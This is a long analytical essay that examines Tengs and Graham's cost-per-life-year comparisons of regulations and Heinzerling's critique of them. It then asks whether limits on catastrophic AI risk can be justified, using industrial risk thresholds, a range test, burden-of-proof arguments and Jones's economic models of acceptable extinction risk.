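Tengs repeated the calculation for the 139 government regulations in the data. They cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 life-years. The same money spent on the regulations that cost the least per life-year would have saved 211,000. Graham told Congress that the country's current spending amounted to "statistical murder".

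### Heinzerling's criticisms and Tengs's replies

In 2001 President Bush nominated Graham to run the part of OMB that reviews federal regulations. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified against him and then set out four criticisms of the research in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). Tengs answered all four in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002). Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* (2002) quotes or paraphrases Tengs's answers point by point, though an opponent's paraphrase may not represent them fully.

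Heinzerling's most damaging criticism is that Tengs and Graham reallocated money that nobody was spending. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the EPA had put only 11 of those into force. Thirty-one of the 90 were bans on asbestos products. The EPA never banned ten of these products, and a federal appeals court overturned the other 21 bans in 1991. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the 1995 list were toxin controls, and none of the nine had ever taken effect. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, had never been formally proposed.

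Tengs told the Senate that in the second study she and Graham had assumed zero use for only 20 of the 185 measures. Heinzerling inferred that they must have counted at least 59 environmental measures as partly in use, although the EPA never put them into force. Tengs explained that the experts she interviewed thought some firms adopted such controls without a rule. Heinzerling found this implausible, because a firm that spends millions of dollars per life saved on cleaner air bears the whole cost while its neighbours get most of the benefit. Heinzerling asked Tengs and Graham which rates of use they had assumed and received no answer. Tengs could have settled the matter by publishing the rates, so the doubt counts against her. There is little doubt about asbestos, because the NCPA report counts an overturned ban as fully in force.

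This error badly distorts the picture of environmental regulation, but it probably has a small effect on the total. All 139 regulations together account for $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion. If none of that money was being spent, the ideal plan would have had $4.11 billion less to spend, and it would have dropped its least efficient purchases first. That would lose about 7,000 life-years at $600,000 per life-year, or about 41,000 at $100,000, compared with the roughly 636,000 that Tengs and Graham estimated the country was forgoing. They had also credited the unused rules with saving lives, so removing those rules would lower the starting figure of 592,000 as well.

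Heinzerling also found some measures entered more than once at different costs. Arsenic controls at glass plants appear once at $2.3 million per life-year and once at $51 million, and controls on phosphorus plants appear five times. If the calculation treated these as separate measures, it could show savings that came only from replacing one analyst's estimate with another's. Analysts' estimates differed by a factor of 22 for glass plants and 20 for a ban on foam insulation, so a tenfold difference between two measures may come entirely from the analysts.

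She also criticizes the study for covering too few kinds of regulation. Of the 90 environmental measures, 50 came under one section of the Clean Air Act that Congress rewrote in 1990, and the 31 asbestos bans came under a provision that the EPA had not used to ban anything since losing in court. Tengs replied that nobody can know whether the measures represent life-saving efforts in general. Heinzerling answered that 81 of the 90 clearly do not represent environmental law as it stood. On either view, the data cannot support a general conclusion about regulation.

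Heinzerling also complained that Tengs and Graham looked for money only in life-saving programmes, and not in spending on bombers, tobacco subsidies or cable television. Tengs defended the restriction as the sensible scientific choice. The complaint does little to weaken the main finding because, as Heinzerling herself pointed out, a wider search could only have found more money for saving lives.

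The third criticism is that a cost per life-year ignores most of what environmental rules are for. Toxic chemicals cause nonfatal harms such as nerve damage and infertility, and they damage rivers and wildlife. Even among deaths, analysts usually count only cancers, because other fatal effects are harder to quantify. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures also have uncounted benefits, so the omission need not favour either side. Heinzerling agreed that they have such benefits but doubted that the omissions balance, since a motorcycle helmet law, for example, doesn't protect ecosystems. OMB supported her main point in a discussion of league tables written after Graham had taken charge of regulatory reviews. It acknowledged that leaving out important benefits may substantially overstate a rule's cost per life-year, and that nobody knows how to rank a rule with large ecological benefits.

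Her fourth criticism is moral. Counting life-years gives less weight to saving old people than young ones, and discounting gives less weight to saving anyone in the future. Tengs and Graham discounted at 5 percent a year, so if a measure saves a 35-year-old who then lives to 77, the last year of that life counts as one-eighth of a year. Both choices make toxin controls look less cost-effective, since cancer mostly kills older people and often appears decades after exposure.

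Graham and Vaupel estimated that a traffic victim loses 41 years of life on average and a cancer victim 16, so by life-years alone, preventing a traffic death counts for 2.6 times as much as preventing a cancer death. If the cancer would have killed its victim 30 years after the exposure, discounting at 5 percent a year shrinks the 16 years to about 2.5 and the traffic victim's 41 to about 17. By this rough calculation, preventing the traffic death counts for about seven times as much. In the 1995 list, toxin control cost 58 times as much per life-year as injury reduction. If the same assumptions lie behind that gap, counting whole lives without discounting would reduce it to about eight times. Heinzerling estimates a larger effect, saying that for some toxin controls discounting raises the cost per life by several orders of magnitude.

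Tengs replied that five extra years count the same whether an old person or a young one receives them. Heinzerling pointed out that the people who can gain only five years are mostly the old and the sick. To defend discounting, Tengs cited a panel of American health economists and an argument known as the Keeler-Cretin paradox. Under this argument, if a life saved next year counts as much as a life saved now, while money earns interest, a planner can always save more lives by waiting another year and so never saves any. Heinzerling objected that the cost of saving lives rises too, and that nobody can prevent an exposure that has already happened.

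Tengs also argued that discounting hardly matters for toxin controls because they save so few lives. This is a weak reply, since discounting can change a rule's cost per life-year sevenfold however few lives it saves. In another article, *Discounting life*, Heinzerling argues that the value of future lives depends on what people owe one another and not on rates of return. Whether to discount matters far more for catastrophes than for cancer. She calculates that at a 5 percent discount rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now would count for less than one death today.

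### What survives of the charge of incoherence

Heinzerling's evidence refutes the claim that federal regulation kills 60,000 Americans a year. More than half of the possible gain came from medicine, about 5 percent from toxin control, and less than 2 percent from moving money between EPA programmes. Tengs agreed with her. She told the Senate that the research was not an analysis of the regulatory system and that anyone who presented it as a study of the EPA was misrepresenting it, although Tengs's co-author had used it to attack regulation more often than anyone else.

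The extreme ratios are also much weaker evidence of incoherence than they seem. A cost of $99 billion per life-year would be evidence of it if the government had made paper mills pay that much, but the EPA never proposed the rule. The most expensive entries therefore mainly show what analysts have costed and agencies have turned down. This suggests that agencies do give some weight to cost.

Some measures that save a life-year for a few hundred dollars don't reach everyone who needs them, while some rules in force cost millions per life-year. Twentyfold errors in the estimates would not close that gap. Tengs and Graham's total is probably roughly right as an estimate of what better priorities could achieve, mostly in medicine. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agencies that regulate dangerous industries contradict one another.

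### Whether a life should cost the same everywhere

Better data would not settle whether unequal costs per life saved are a fault, because a critic who calls them one must also assume that regulators should demand the same spending for every life they protect.

Two arguments support the principle. The first is that it saves more lives for the same money. If the last $10 million that factories spend on clean air prevents one death and the same sum would prevent 50 deaths on the roads, moving it saves 49 people. The argument applies to the cost of each agency's next step, not to its average cost. Graham and Vaupel's figures for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in making plastics, show how steeply the cost can rise from one step to the next. Limiting acrylonitrile in workplace air to two parts per million cost $3.5 million per life saved. Going from two parts to one cost $28.8 million per life,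 and going from one to 0.2 cost $169.2 million. An agency's first step could therefore cost as little per life saved as another agency's, while its last step cost nearly fifty times as much.

The other argument appeals to equality. A government that requires $5.4 million of spending to give one person an extra year of life, but will not spend $236 to do the same for another, seems to treat the second person as worth less. This is a serious charge against a democracy, and it doesn't depend on valuing efficiency.

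Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, is one of the best-known defenders of this way of thinking. In 2001, while at the University of Chicago, he wrote a letter to the Senate, printed in the Congressional Record, giving Graham's nomination "the strongest possible support". In *Risk and Reason* (2002) he argued that public fear follows vivid and recent events, that politicians respond to the fear, and that comparing costs and benefits helps to correct the resulting mistakes. But in *Valuing Life: A Plea for Disaggregation* (2004) he objected to agencies' use of a uniform figure for the value of a life, because people would pay more to avoid some deaths than others. On his view, spending more to prevent a cancer than a car crash is consistent if the difference reflects what people would pay.

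Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman made the opposing case in *Priceless* (2004), arguing that money values cannot capture the worth of life, health and nature, and that totals of costs and benefits conceal who bears a risk and who profits from it. A legislature that cares about these things may reasonably demand more protection in one place than another. Keating, a professor of law and philosophy at the University of Southern California, argues that there are alternatives to economic efficiency besides treating life as beyond all price and forbidding every trade-off. If he is right, critics of equal cost per life can accept that cost matters, but they still have to show that consent, blame, dread or some other consideration explains the existing differences.

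Consent explains some of the inconsistencies well. In Graham and Vaupel's comparison, making motorcyclists wear helmets saved lives at no net cost, while a first limit on carcinogens in drinking water cost $3.9 million per life saved. A legislature that required the water limit but not helmets would look absurd if judged only by cost per life saved. But riders can choose to wear helmets without a law, while people can't choose the chemicals in their public water supply. Legislators who leave helmets optional accept more deaths for the sake of freedom, and a table that lists only money and deaths leaves that reason out.

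Consent cannot explain why the rule on phosphorus plants cost about 23,000 times as much per life-year as sickle cell screening, because a newborn has no more choice than someone who breathes a plant's emissions. Blame explains more, since the plant's owners create the radioactive dust and nobody is responsible for an inherited disease. That is a good reason to make the owners pay, even a great deal, but it doesn't explain why a fifth of black newborns went unscreened when, by Tengs's estimate, testing them would have cost $45,000 a year. Fairness can't explain it either, since it would favor screening for a disease that in America mostly affects black families.

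Dread may justify paying more to prevent a death from cancer than a death on the road. In the 1981 comparison, requiring air bags instead of leaving the rules as they were cost at most $408,000 per life saved. That is about a tenth of the cost per life of the first limit on carcinogens in water, and a public that fears cancer much more than crashes might accept the difference. Dread does not explain the differences among the three acrylonitrile limits, however, because the cancer and the workers are the same at every step while the cost per life rises nearly fiftyfold. A regulator who gives dread great weight still has to decide when a stricter limit costs too much.

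The objection that rules protect more than lives is strongest where agencies have measured the other benefits. An EPA rule on petroleum refineries in OMB's table added fewer than ten life-years annually, but its other benefits were worth more than its cost. Another EPA rule, on nitrogen oxides from power plants and factories, cost between $373,000 and $714,000 per life-year, seven to 14 times as much as protecting car passengers' heads. The EPA had not put a value on damage to lungs, estuaries and forests, or on some of the deaths from ozone, so OMB could not say how much of the gap came from those omissions.

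Tengs and Graham's rearrangement also assumes that money can move freely between programmes. The NCPA report states that it does not distinguish public spending from private, voluntary spending. If the EPA repealed its phosphorus rule, the plants' owners would keep the $2.8 million a year, and the agency could not send it to a hospital. The assumption is much more reasonable within medicine, where the same insurers and public programmes often pay for both of the treatments being compared. Screening women aged 50 to 65 for breast cancer every three years costs about $2,700 per life-year, against $158,000 for heart transplants, and a health insurer could pay for more of one and less of the other. The difficulty of moving money also does not excuse an agency from considering consistency when it writes a new rule. The agency has no old budget to move, and it can look at what other agencies demand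 before deciding how much to make an industry spend.

Research on public values supports treating public protection differently from private care, though perhaps not treating one regulation differently from another. Finkel and Johnson (2018), in *The Limits of Self-Interest*, point out that economists derive the value of a statistical life (VSL) from tiny personal risks, while agencies apply it to rules that may prevent thousands of deaths. In 2012 they asked 744 Americans about whole programmes, starting from a rule that cost $1 billion or saved 1,000 lives. The average value per life was between $5.5 million and $31.5 million, depending on how the researchers treated extreme answers, while many agencies were using about $9 million. They suggest that people may value lives more highly when they act together for a shared purpose, but the range is too wide to establish this. If it is true,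 society should pay more per life under every public rule, which would not explain why two rules differ.

One pair of measures is hard to defend on any of these grounds. In 2002, when Heinzerling and Tengs were arguing, the EPA had a rule on benzene from waste operations that cost $19 million per life-year. It had no ban on asbestos in brake blocks, which Tengs had priced at $29,000 per life-year. Both substances cause cancer, companies are responsible for both exposures, and the same agency regulates them. Some of the difference might be because the asbestos ban would mainly protect workers, who are paid. But the benzene rule cost about 650 times as much, and a twentyfold error in either estimate would still leave a thirtyfold gap. The difference arose because the measures came under different laws. The benzene rule came under the Clean Air Act's two-step method, which leaves cost to the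 second step. The asbestos bans came under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and the court that overturned them disagreed partly with the EPA's cost-benefit analysis. Heinzerling's correction to the data makes this inconsistency worse, because Tengs had counted the cheap ban as in force. The EPA did not succeed in banning asbestos brake blocks until 2024. Few lives were at stake, however. By Heinzerling's count, all the cheap asbestos and benzene measures that the EPA lacked would together have saved 24 people.

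## The argument that no AI limit can be defended, premise by premise

Cases like the EPA's costly benzene rule and missing asbestos ban lead some people to distrust every existing limit. Several claims connect that distrust to the conclusion that nobody can defend a limit on AI risk:

1. Regulators tolerate very different levels of risk from different hazards.
2. No morally relevant difference between the hazards explains this variation, so the levels are arbitrary.
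3. A figure with an arbitrary origin gives nobody a reason to adopt it for a new hazard.
4. Only such figures could justify a limit on catastrophic risk from AI.
5. Therefore nobody can defend any limit on catastrophic risk from AI.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because the writers who say something close to one of its premises don't draw its conclusion. Koessler and colleagues report that limits on large accidents vary widely, yet they want regulators to set limits for AI. Graham and Tengs saw no good reason for much of the variation in cost per life saved, but they took that variation as a reason to spend the money better, which assumes that some priorities are better than others. Campos and colleagues would require anyone who departs from other industries' norms to justify doing so, but they accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification. The argument is still worth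 testing, because each premise is plausible on its own and together they imply the conclusion.

### Whether moral differences explain the variation

The highest accepted frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people differs 100,000-fold between countries, and 10,000-fold even among limits for single industrial sites. Consent, the vulnerability of the people exposed, and the British duty to keep reducing risk explain part of this variation, but not why the accepted frequency of serious reactor core damage is ten times higher in the United States than in France.

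Some of the remaining variation may not be a fault. A person is inconsistent if he refuses to pay $100 for one safety device and then pays $10,000 for another that is no better, but two people can spend different amounts on safety without any inconsistency. Swiss and British authorities answer to different publics, who may want different amounts of protection and be entitled to them. The charge of inconsistency is therefore stronger against a single agency, such as the EPA, than against the world's regulators together. This defence of national differences is weaker for AI limits. Koessler and colleagues point out that an AI limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their services globally. Most of the people exposed would then live outside the country that set the limit.

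The claim that no moral difference explains the variation is also hard to combine with the rest of the argument. Anyone who is sure of it must have some idea of which differences would matter. If consent and the number of deaths matter and the wording of a statute doesn't, a regulator can use the first two to choose a limit for AI. Someone who accepts the whole argument can answer that it is easier to know what matters than how much it matters, and that setting a number requires both. This is a fair answer, but anyone who gives it accepts that some limits are worse than others.

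### Whether inconsistency discredits every rule

When two rules conflict, at least one of them may be wrong, but it doesn't follow that both are, or that every other rule is. A critic can look for the mistake by comparing what each rule costs with the value of the life-years it saves, as the benzene and asbestos measures show. If preventing a death is worth $10 million and saves about forty years of life, a life-year is worth roughly $250,000. By that standard, the ban on asbestos in brake blocks was well worth having at $29,000 per life-year, and the benzene rule was far too expensive at $19 million. Neither finding would affect a rule that cost $200,000 per life-year. The standard is rough, and a twentyfold error in the estimates would reverse the conclusion about asbestos, though not the one about benzene. Heinzerling would reject the standard, but she would need another one to call either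 decision a mistake.

Limits on catastrophes are harder to sort in this way because regulators have no agreed standard for judging them. If Britain and Switzerland were trying to answer the same question, a regulator could know that at least one of their limits was wrong without knowing which. That would make it hard to choose one to copy, but it would be far from showing that neither is defensible.

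### Where a figure came from and whether it is justified

The history of a limit explains why a regulator chose the figure, but it does not settle whether the figure is a good one. Philosophers call confusing these two questions the genetic fallacy.

During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. He may have had no argument for three rather than two or thirty, but anyone can assess the figure without knowing how he arrived at it. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, and the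 war killed more people than that on an average day. Someone who thought the bomb might prevent a Nazi victory could therefore defend Compton's limit. Someone who also counted all the people who would never be born could call it much too lax.

OSHA's benchmark of one death per 1,000 workers has an equally casual origin, in an example that Justice Stevens gave in the Benzene case, but people can still argue about the figure itself. Over a 45-year working life, it comes to about one death per 45,000 workers a year. MIRI puts the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash at about one in 10,000, so a defender could say the benchmark is less than a quarter of the risk of driving. A critic could reply that drivers choose their risk, while workers often can't avoid theirs.

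A figure's origin does matter when the only reason for using it is trust in the people who chose it. If a regulator copies a Dutch limit because it assumes Dutch engineers had good reasons, and then learns that they picked it to match a neighbour's, the regulator has lost its reason for copying the limit. This objection may apply to much copying, since most of the countries that Rose and colleagues reviewed had adapted British or Dutch limits with slight changes. The claim that arbitrary figures give no reason for adopting them is therefore right about copying based on trust alone, but not about a regulator who takes a figure from elsewhere and then finds independent arguments for it.

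### Arbitrary points and arbitrary ranges

Even a well-argued limit will be partly arbitrary, as the age of majority is. Most countries treat people as adults at 18. No fact about human development makes 18 better than 17 or 19, and a legislature could defend any of the three. It could not defend six or forty, because six-year-olds can't manage their own affairs and most people can do so long before forty. Facts about how people mature determine roughly where the defensible range begins and ends, but the choice of an exact age within it is arbitrary. The law still needs an exact age, since a bank can't examine the maturity of every customer who signs a contract. Some countries have chosen 21, and people don't generally treat that disagreement as a reason to let children sign contracts.

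Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made the same point about a tax. In *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages that applied to loans of five years or more and exempted shorter ones. Holmes dissented, with three other justices. He wrote that any line between childhood and maturity, or night and day, looks arbitrary if we ignore the need for a line, so judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Justice Brandeis added a long list of lines that the Court had upheld, including a fire inspection law for hotels with at least 50 rooms and a rule requiring washrooms at mines where 20 workers asked for one. The majority objected to taxing long loans and exempting short ones at all, not to the choice of 60 months over 59. The justices therefore disagreed about whether the distinction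 was reasonable, which is also the right question to ask about a risk limit.

The legal scholar Vermeule (2015), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, extends the idea to genuine uncertainty, where nobody can attach probabilities to outcomes. An agency may then have no reason to prefer one option to another, but good reason to choose one. He argues that even flipping a coin may be rational, and that courts should defer to the result. *Thin Rationality Review*, which he wrote with Jacob Gersen, adds that American law does not make agencies assume the worst. The Supreme Court has consistently overturned judges who tried to impose worst-case assumptions, so an agency may choose how pessimistic to be. These arguments would protect a regulator who picks either a strict or a lax AI limit. They concern what courts should accept, and a choice that survives in court may still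 be bad for the people exposed to the risk.

The sceptic can respond that the range of risk limits is itself arbitrary because it is so wide. Countries' ages of majority differ by a few years, whereas their limits on a 1,000-death accident differ by a factor of 100,000. An equally wide spread in the age of majority would run from about five hours to sixty years. If countries disagreed that much, nobody could call the choice of 18 a harmless matter of drawing the line somewhere. But even then, legislators would all agree that a one-hour-old baby is not an adult.

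### The range test

Risk limits can settle some cases in the same way, through a range test. If a risk exceeds every limit that a regulator might reasonably borrow, the regulator can forbid it without assuming that any of those limits is correct.

The MIRI essay applies an informal version. Its author, who used to assess risks for ExxonMobil, estimates that the largest single risk a well-run American oil company routinely accepts is very roughly a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing one person. He compares this with the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI in a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The second figure is far larger, but he acknowledges that it covers the whole field, not one project in one year, and that the comparison leaves out AI's benefits and the lives of future people.

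A fair comparison has to use the same harm and the same period. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 or more people. The table below spreads that chance, and some smaller ones, evenly over a stated period. It compares each yearly chance with the eight upper limits for accidents of that size in Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Flanders and Hong Kong, and in the NFPA's standard for gas terminals.

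| Chance of the disaster | Yearly chance | Compared with the eight limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 within a year | 1 in 100 | Above all eight, and 100 times the loosest |
| 1 in 100 within ten years | About 1 in 1,000 | Above all eight, and ten times the loosest |
| 1 in 100 within a century | About 1 in 10,000 | Above seven, and equal to the British transport limit |
| 1 in 10,000 within ten years | About 1 in 100,000 | Above six, and equal to HSE's limit for one site |
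| 1 in a million within ten years | About 1 in 10 million | Above four and below four |
| 1 in a billion within ten years | About 1 in 10 billion | Below all eight |

A 1 percent chance within a year or a decade exceeds every limit, so for that risk it doesn't matter whether the British or the Swiss limits are right. Between about one in 10,000 and one in a billion a year, a risk exceeds some limits but not others, so a regulator needs a reason to choose among them.

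Limits on individual risk give the same stopping point for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because each person's yearly risk would equal the probability of the event. Britain's maximum for a member of the public is one in 10,000 a year. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction is 100 times higher, and nearly three times NASA's limit for astronauts on a single mission. MIRI notes that about 1 percent of crewed launches have failed, so the risk tolerated in spaceflight appears to be higher than the published limit. This doesn't justify imposing a 1 percent risk on the public, because astronauts volunteer.

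The risk level at which the range test stops giving a clear answer depends on the size of the disaster. Some AI laws count more than fifty deaths as a catastrophe. For fifty deaths, the British transport rule allows a yearly chance of up to one in 500, and HSE's rule for a single site allows up to one in 5,000. A 1 percent chance spread over ten years is about one in 1,000 a year, which would pass the transport rule and fail HSE's, so the range test could not settle it. For millions of deaths, the sloping lines would forbid risks much smaller than one in 10,000, but only if a regulator extended them far beyond the accidents they were written for. MIRI argues that even if the probability of catastrophe were a few orders of magnitude lower, AI would still be in a region of risk that perhaps nobody has occupied since the Manhattan Project. That may be true, but the range test would no longer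 show it unless the lines were extended in this way. If a 5 percent chance over a century fell to 0.005 percent, the yearly chance would be one in two million, which most individual limits for the public would allow.

A developer could also pass by dividing its risks. Suppose it has a yearly chance of one in 20,000 of causing a biological disaster, the same chance of causing a cyber disaster, and the same chance of losing control of a system. Each risk is below the British transport limit, but together they come to about one in 6,700, which is above it. Koessler and colleagues describe how American launch regulators avoided this problem by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total. AI regulators would likewise have to decide whether a limit covers one model, one developer or the whole industry.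 If ten developers equally share a 1 percent risk over ten years, each contributes only one in 10,000 a year, and none of them fails the test on its own.

Someone could also reject the range itself. All eight limits apply to industries whose benefits are modest beside those that optimists expect from AI, and greater benefits can justify a looser limit. Anyone who uses this argument to justify a 1 percent yearly chance of 1,000 deaths must show that AI deserves a limit 100 times looser than the loosest of the eight. In some economic models, large enough gains do justify large risks, but anyone who relies on those models is arguing for a lax limit and has given up the claim that no limit can be justified.

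The number of limits on the list adds little support, because many derive from British or Dutch rules and are not independent opinions. The test shows only that anyone who would accept even one of the eight limits has to reject a 1 percent yearly chance.

### Reasons that do not come from existing figures

The premise that only existing figures could justify an AI limit is the weakest in the argument. Regulators mostly copy existing figures, but they have other methods. Koessler and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. They say few regulators have done such an analysis systematically, and name shipping as an exception. Maritime regulators worked out from aviation how much benefit to society should accompany each death, then calculated a limit for ships by applying that ratio to the benefits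 of shipping, which they estimated from company revenues. Estimating benefits this way would work badly for AI, because revenues would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

Some grounds for a limit don't require calculating an acceptable level of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces intolerable-risk thresholds and red lines for AI to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their benefits. Governments banned biological weapons by treaty without first agreeing on a tolerable yearly probability of an epidemic. This is a good precedent for forbidding a developer to build a weapon or to release a system designed to help others build one. It is a weaker precedent for restricting a general-purpose model that might help an attacker against its developer's wishes, because nearly every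 useful technology, including electricity, carries some chance of contributing to a disaster and would be ruled out by an absolute ban on any such chance.

A limit can also gain authority from how it is set. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set AI limits, since the public bears much of the harm. A legislature that chose a limit after open debate would have a reason to enforce it even if the Dutch used a different number. The debate would still have to include arguments about what the number should be.

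### The same argument against a lax limit

If the sceptic's argument were sound, it would defeat a limit of one in a hundred a year as well as one in a million, because both would need the justification the sceptic says is missing. It would also defeat the present arrangement, in which most developers describe the harms they want to prevent and set capability thresholds, but state no maximum probability of harm. A company that states no maximum still implicitly tolerates some probability of harm, and that tolerance has no better basis than a regulator's.

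The record suggests that AI risk limits usually have worse origins than the British transport limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in December 2025 that none of the companies it assessed had documented a process for setting a risk tolerance. None defined its tolerance by both severity and probability, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance and for justifying departures from industry norms. The British transport limit may be hard to defend, but critics can at least read it and object.

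An implied tolerance can also drift. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when developers judge each model against changing baselines, total risk may rise without anyone noticing. If each new model is 10 percent riskier than the last, and every company accepts that increase as small, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the starting level, though nobody would have decided to accept that much. A sceptic who rejects fixed limits because nobody can justify their level should be at least as worried by a level that changes without anyone choosing it.

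The sceptic may agree that no policy is justified, including the present one. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help companies, which still have to decide whether to release models. They still have reasons to set a limit in advance. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable after they have estimated it, and that a prior limit makes this harder. The benefit comes partly from choosing the limit before the results are in, so the number doesn't have to be exactly right. They also note that a company facing a limit has more reason to produce a low estimate. Any limit therefore needs outside checks on the estimates.

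### The burden of proof

The sceptic's best reply to the charge of symmetry is that whoever restricts bears the burden of proof. On this view, people and companies may do as they like until someone gives a good reason to stop them, so developers may release their models if nobody can justify a limit. The absence of a limit needs no justification. American law sometimes works this way. In the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit because the agency had not first found a significant risk.

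A presumption of freedom is most persuasive when people risk only themselves, as when someone climbs a mountain without a permit. It is a poor reason to let a company expose millions of people to a danger they haven't agreed to, because their freedom and safety are also at stake. Some other laws put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design meets the FAA's standard before the aircraft carries passengers, and a British factory has to show that it has reduced its risks as far as reasonably practicable. The principle that restrictions need reasons doesn't show why AI should be treated like benzene in an American workplace rather than like an aircraft, so the sceptic would need another argument.

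Even if the burden lies on the regulator, the regulator can meet it for large risks by using the range test. The regulator has to show that a risk is too high, and can do so without showing exactly where acceptable risk ends. Stevens required no exact boundary, and a 1 percent chance of killing thousands of people is well above his one-in-a-thousand example of a significant risk.

The burden-of-proof reply is much stronger when it concerns the probability rather than the limit. A regulator who calls a 1 percent risk intolerable must still show that a particular model's risk is anywhere near that level, which is hard without reliable estimates. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers. Neither can produce a good estimate alone, so putting the whole burden on one would give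 the other a reason to withhold what it knows.

The burden of proof also matters where the existing limits disagree, which for a disaster that kills 1,000 people is roughly between one in 10,000 and one in a billion a year. A regulator who wants the stricter Swiss limit should give developers a better reason than that the Swiss use it, and a developer who wants the looser British limit should explain to the public why it should bear the extra risk.

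## Economic models of how much AI risk to accept

A regulator who doesn't want to choose between the British and Swiss limits could instead set one by asking how much risk AI's benefits would justify. Economists have tried this for the most extreme case, a technology that might make everyone far richer or kill everyone. They don't use a risk limit from another industry, but most take the value of a statistical life (VSL) from American policy, and all have to assume how fast AI would make people richer and how much good the extra wealth would do.

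### Finding the cutoff

The best-known calculation comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He imagines a planner who decides on everyone's behalf whether to adopt an advanced AI system. Without it, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the American rate over the past 150 years. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but at the moment of adoption there is a single chance that everyone dies. The planner adds up well-being over all future years in each case, giving later years less weight and counting death as zero. Adoption is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below this cutoff:

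cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

If AI doubled welfare, for example, the planner would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

Jones measures welfare with a utility function, a rule for how much a person gains from consuming more. He uses a standard one, u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ/(1−γ), where c is yearly consumption, with today's American average set to 1. The parameter γ (gamma) controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead.

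The VSL determines ū. It implies that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, about six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year. When γ is 2, u(c) = ū − 1/c, where c is 1 today, so ū has to be 7 for a year of life to be worth 6 today. Someone twice as rich gets a utility of 6.5 from a year of life, someone ten times as rich gets 6.9, and utility never exceeds 7. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and has no ceiling. Someone 55 times as rich gets about 10.

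In calculating the cutoff for γ = 2, Jones discounts well-being by 2 percent a year, with 1 percent for impatience (after allowing for births) and 1 percent for the yearly chance of dying.

1. A constant 7 a year, discounted at 2 percent, is worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350.
2. Without AI, the 1/c that the formula subtracts shrinks by 2 percent a year as people get richer. Its total is 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325.
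3. With AI, it shrinks by 10 percent a year. Its total is 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7.
4. The cutoff is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 percent.

AI makes the future about 5 percent better, so it justifies at most about a 5 percent chance of having no future. This is a break-even point, so if a regulator allowed a 4.9 percent risk, the expected loss would cancel almost all of AI's expected benefit.

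### The results

The 2023 paper gives cutoffs for three values of γ and three versions of what AI might deliver.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones published a later version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In slides for a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, he summarised its cutoffs as 33 percent with logarithmic utility, 2 percent or less when γ is 2 or 3, and 25 percent when γ is 3 and AI halves the death rate. The cutoff for γ = 2 is less than half what it was in the working paper, though the pattern is the same.

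A simpler model in the 2023 paper also produces the 33 percent figure. The planner chooses how many years to run an AI system that brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. A year of life is worth six times yearly consumption today, and the planner should stop when that multiple reaches growth divided by risk, which is ten. With logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ at 2 it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, growth divided by risk is only five, which is already below today's multiple, so the planner should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up". A cutoff for a one-time risk avoids this problem because calculating it doesn't require knowing the actual risk.

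Halving the death rate raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk much more than infinite wealth does, unless utility is close to logarithmic. In the model, 1 percent of people die each year without AI and half a percent with it, so life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. These extra years keep their value, while extra wealth soon adds little to the value of a year of life. The lower death rate also offsets the risk of extinction directly, since both change the chance of dying.

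The decision therefore depends on a medical forecast. With γ at 2, the planner should reject a 5 percent risk of extinction if AI brings only growth, but accept a 10 percent risk if AI also halves the death rate. These are the two median estimates of the risk in the 2023 expert survey. The forecast must also cover what people could achieve without the risky system. If ordinary medicine would bring half of the improvement anyway, the 29 percent cutoff falls to about 18 percent.

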